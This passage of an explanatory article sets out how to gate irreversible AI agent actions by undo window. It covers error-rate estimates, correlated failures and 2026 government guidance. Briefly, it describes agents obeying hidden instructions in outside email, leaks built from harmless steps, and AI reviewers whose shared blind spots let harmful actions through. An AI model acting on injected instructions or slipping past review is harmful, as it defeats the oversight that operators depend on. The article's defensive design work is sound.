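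| Action | Undo window | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a private file with a saved copy | Until the copy expires, though later edits make it harder | Allow |
| Overwriting a file that has no copy | None | Save a copy first, then allow |
| Deleting a database with 48-hour retention | 48 hours | Allow if someone will be available in time, otherwise hold for approval |
| Deleting a database without retention | None | Add retention or a separate backup first, and require approval until then |
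| Emailing someone outside the company | Up to 30 seconds in Gmail | Delay routine messages in a queue that someone checks, and require approval for sensitive ones |
| Publishing a package | Up to 72 hours on npm if nothing depends on it, but seconds for anyone who installs it | Stage it, then require approval |
| Posting a password or key publicly | None, since rotation only limits later use | Block automatically |
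| Charging a customer's card | Until settlement for a void, with a refund possible afterward | Allow up to a total limit, and require approval above it |
| Sending an instant payment | None without the recipient's help | Require approval for new recipients and large amounts |
| Giving someone access to a system | The permission can be withdrawn quickly, but not what the person has already read | Require approval, and make the permission expire |

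These policies assume typical losses, and the rule can override any of them when the losses are unusual. A test database without retention may be worth too little to justify spending a minute on approving its deletion. A $20 instant payment to a regular supplier doesn't need approval either, although it is just as final as a $20,000 one.

Giving access is the easiest action to misclassify as reversible, because the command has an exact inverse. If an agent gives a stranger access to the customer records at 14:00 and an administrator withdraws it at 14:05, the permissions are back to normal, but the stranger may still have a copy of every record.

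### Estimating how often an agent is wrong

Few operators know p, and a clean record gives only an upper limit, using the same 3 ÷ n calculation as for drills. After 10,000 deletions without a harmful one, p could plausibly be as high as 0.0003, three times the figure in the example. The break-even undo window would then be 30 hours instead of 16.6. Supporting the example's figure of 0.0001 would take about 30,000 clean deletions.

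Even that many would be reassuring only if the agent and its work stayed the same. A new model, tool, set of instructions or kind of task can suddenly change p. The record is also only as reliable as the detection behind it, since a harmful action that nobody noticed counts as clean.

It can be easier to calculate the value of p at which the decision changes:

p = c ÷ (q × g × L)

For a permanent deletion in the example, this comes to 1 in 40,000. The operator then has to decide whether harmful mistakes are rarer than that, which is easier than estimating an exact rate. It would take 120,000 deletions without a harmful mistake to support the conclusion that they are. Until then, it is safer to keep the gate on high-stakes actions that nobody can undo and relax it first for those with long undo windows.

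An agent's record of past mistakes is weak evidence of how it will handle attacks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore treats an attacker's ability to influence the agent's inputs as a separate criterion. An agent that has handled 100,000 internal requests without a problem could still follow hidden instructions in the first outside email it reads. For an agent that receives input from strangers, p depends partly on how much an attacker would gain.

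Operators can measure g more directly with test requests like those in Anthropic's experiment. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long their reviews take.

### Harmful sequences of harmless steps

Applying the rule to each action separately can miss the damage from many small ones. If an agent issues a $50 refund with the same p and g as before, the most a gate could save is 0.4 cents, so the refund isn't worth reviewing. But a fault that makes the agent issue 1,000 of these refunds costs $50,000. A daily limit on the total refunded would cap this loss without a review of every refund.

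Other sequences become harmful because a later step is harder to reverse than the first. IMDA describes an agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads other steps in the supply chain to order too much or too little stock. The figure is easy to correct, but the supplier may already have shipped the goods. The undo window for the false figure closes when the system places an order that the company can't cancel. It makes sense to put the gate before the order, so a reviewer can compare the quantity with recent sales.

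The same applies to disclosures. A rule based only on the current action could allow every step of a leak. Waghmare and Sufi avoided this by also basing their gate's decisions on what the agent had already read.

Someone outside the company may be the first to notice the result of a long sequence of agent actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends giving each action an identifier and a public contact point that leads to its record, so that a customer can challenge a mistake without access to an employee's agent. This could shorten the time it takes to detect harms that don't appear on the operator's screens. The paper also recommends keeping the evidence long enough for people to discover the effect and respond, with a limit to avoid indefinite surveillance.

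### Agents that make the same mistake

The rule adds up expected losses as if mistakes happened independently. But agents that use the same model or follow the same faulty instructions may all make mistakes at once, and the people fixing them can then run out of time.

Suppose 100 agents each delete a database at noon, and each deletion can be undone for 24 hours. An engineer notices after four hours and needs half an hour to restore each database. Working without a break, the engineer can restore 40 in the remaining 20 hours, and the other 60 are lost. If the same 100 mistakes had happened on different days, the engineer could have reversed them all. Batch limits and staged releases reduce this risk because fewer agents can fail before somebody notices.

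Correlated errors also weaken automated review. Suppose three AI reviewers each miss 20% of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, all three miss:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

Now suppose the three reviewers share a blind spot that covers 10% of harmful actions, and their other misses are independent. Each reviewer still misses 20% of harmful actions overall, but about 10.1% now get past all three. Testing each reviewer alone would not reveal the difference between the two cases.

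*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring how independent a checking model's errors are from those of the acting model, and it ranks fixed rules and formal proofs above learned checkers. A rule that forbids deleting anything tagged "live" doesn't share the acting model's errors, but it fails if someone tagged the database incorrectly.

### Official guidance on irreversible actions

Under government guidance published in 2026, people should approve some irreversible actions, but the actions named and the level of autonomy allowed vary between documents.

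The strictest guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), comes from six cybersecurity agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. CISA (2026) announced it on May 1. It advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency. It recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring human approval before actions where an error could do serious harm, such as system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

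The agencies also single out requests to delete logs or audit records, which the system should hold until a person approves them. This gate is worthwhile even if the logs themselves have little value, because without them an operator may not be able to find or reverse the agent's other actions. Deleting the logs therefore raises q for all of those actions.

For higher-stakes actions, the agencies recommend requiring both human approval and agreement among several agents. For moderate-stakes actions, they suggest requiring only agreement among agents, which gives much less protection if the agents all tend to miss the same problems.

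IMDA's framework, updated on May 20, lists permanent deletion, sending communications and making payments as examples of irreversible actions that may need approval. It also recommends denying an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable. The list of examples is easy to use but broad. If an agent sends 1,000 emails a day and each takes 30 seconds to approve, reviewing them takes more than eight hours. IMDA does warn about reviewer fatigue and suggests that users set their own boundaries, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount.

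Even IMDA's example of an easily reversed action, scheduling a meeting, is debatable. IMDA contrasts it with emailing outsiders because an agent can reschedule a meeting. But according to IT Brew's article, Combs added a confirmation step to a scheduling agent because it might book a meeting with the wrong person. An invitation is also a message, and it may reveal a sales plan to a competitor before anyone reschedules.

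One of IMDA's case studies shows a working system of tiers. Dayos, a company that automates business software, scored its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step:

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act after the user confirms |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections, accounting updates | Diagnose, then act with an engineer's approval |
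| 3 | 10% | Changes to live systems, security and permissions | Nothing |

An employee audits a sample of Tier 1 actions every two weeks. Dayos considers this enough because it classes every Tier 1 action as fully reversible. But a wrongly granted access request that only the audit would reveal would stand for a week on average, and longer if the sample missed it. The person with access could copy files in the meantime. The user's confirmation doesn't help if that user is an attacker. Dayos could send access requests for sensitive systems to Tier 2 and still keep most of the speed.

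The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on August 20 after several incidents involving AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC recommends isolated environments, human oversight and tightly controlled access, and that formal guidance will replace the interim advice. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the NCSC bases the level of human involvement on the consequences of unexpected behavior. People may approve actions beforehand, watch and intervene, or not review them at all. Watching is a safeguard only if the watcher can respond while the action can still be undone, so it suits a soft deletion much better than an instant payment.

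The Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) covers financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms in the UK. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the regulator is mainly concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investments "at speed and scale". Firms must work out which of these activities require authorization. Authorization permits a firm to offer a service, so an authorized firm may still need a gate on individual payments.

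In the US, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* aims to encourage industry-developed standards and open protocols. Agents have no uniform way to find out how long an action stays reversible, and common standards could help with that. Waghmare and Sufi's tool records have an optional field for the undo window. If services published this window for each operation, a gate could compare it with the operator's response times.

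### Reporting deadlines are not repair times

Some new laws also set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York will require large developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, starting January 1, 2027. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days. Both deadlines apply to notifying the authorities, not to stopping an agent or repairing the damage.

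They also apply to large developers, not to every business that uses an agent, so an operator shouldn't adopt them as response targets. A company that took 72 hours to respond to a deleted database would miss a 48-hour undo window by a day, and one that took 15 days would miss it by 13 days.
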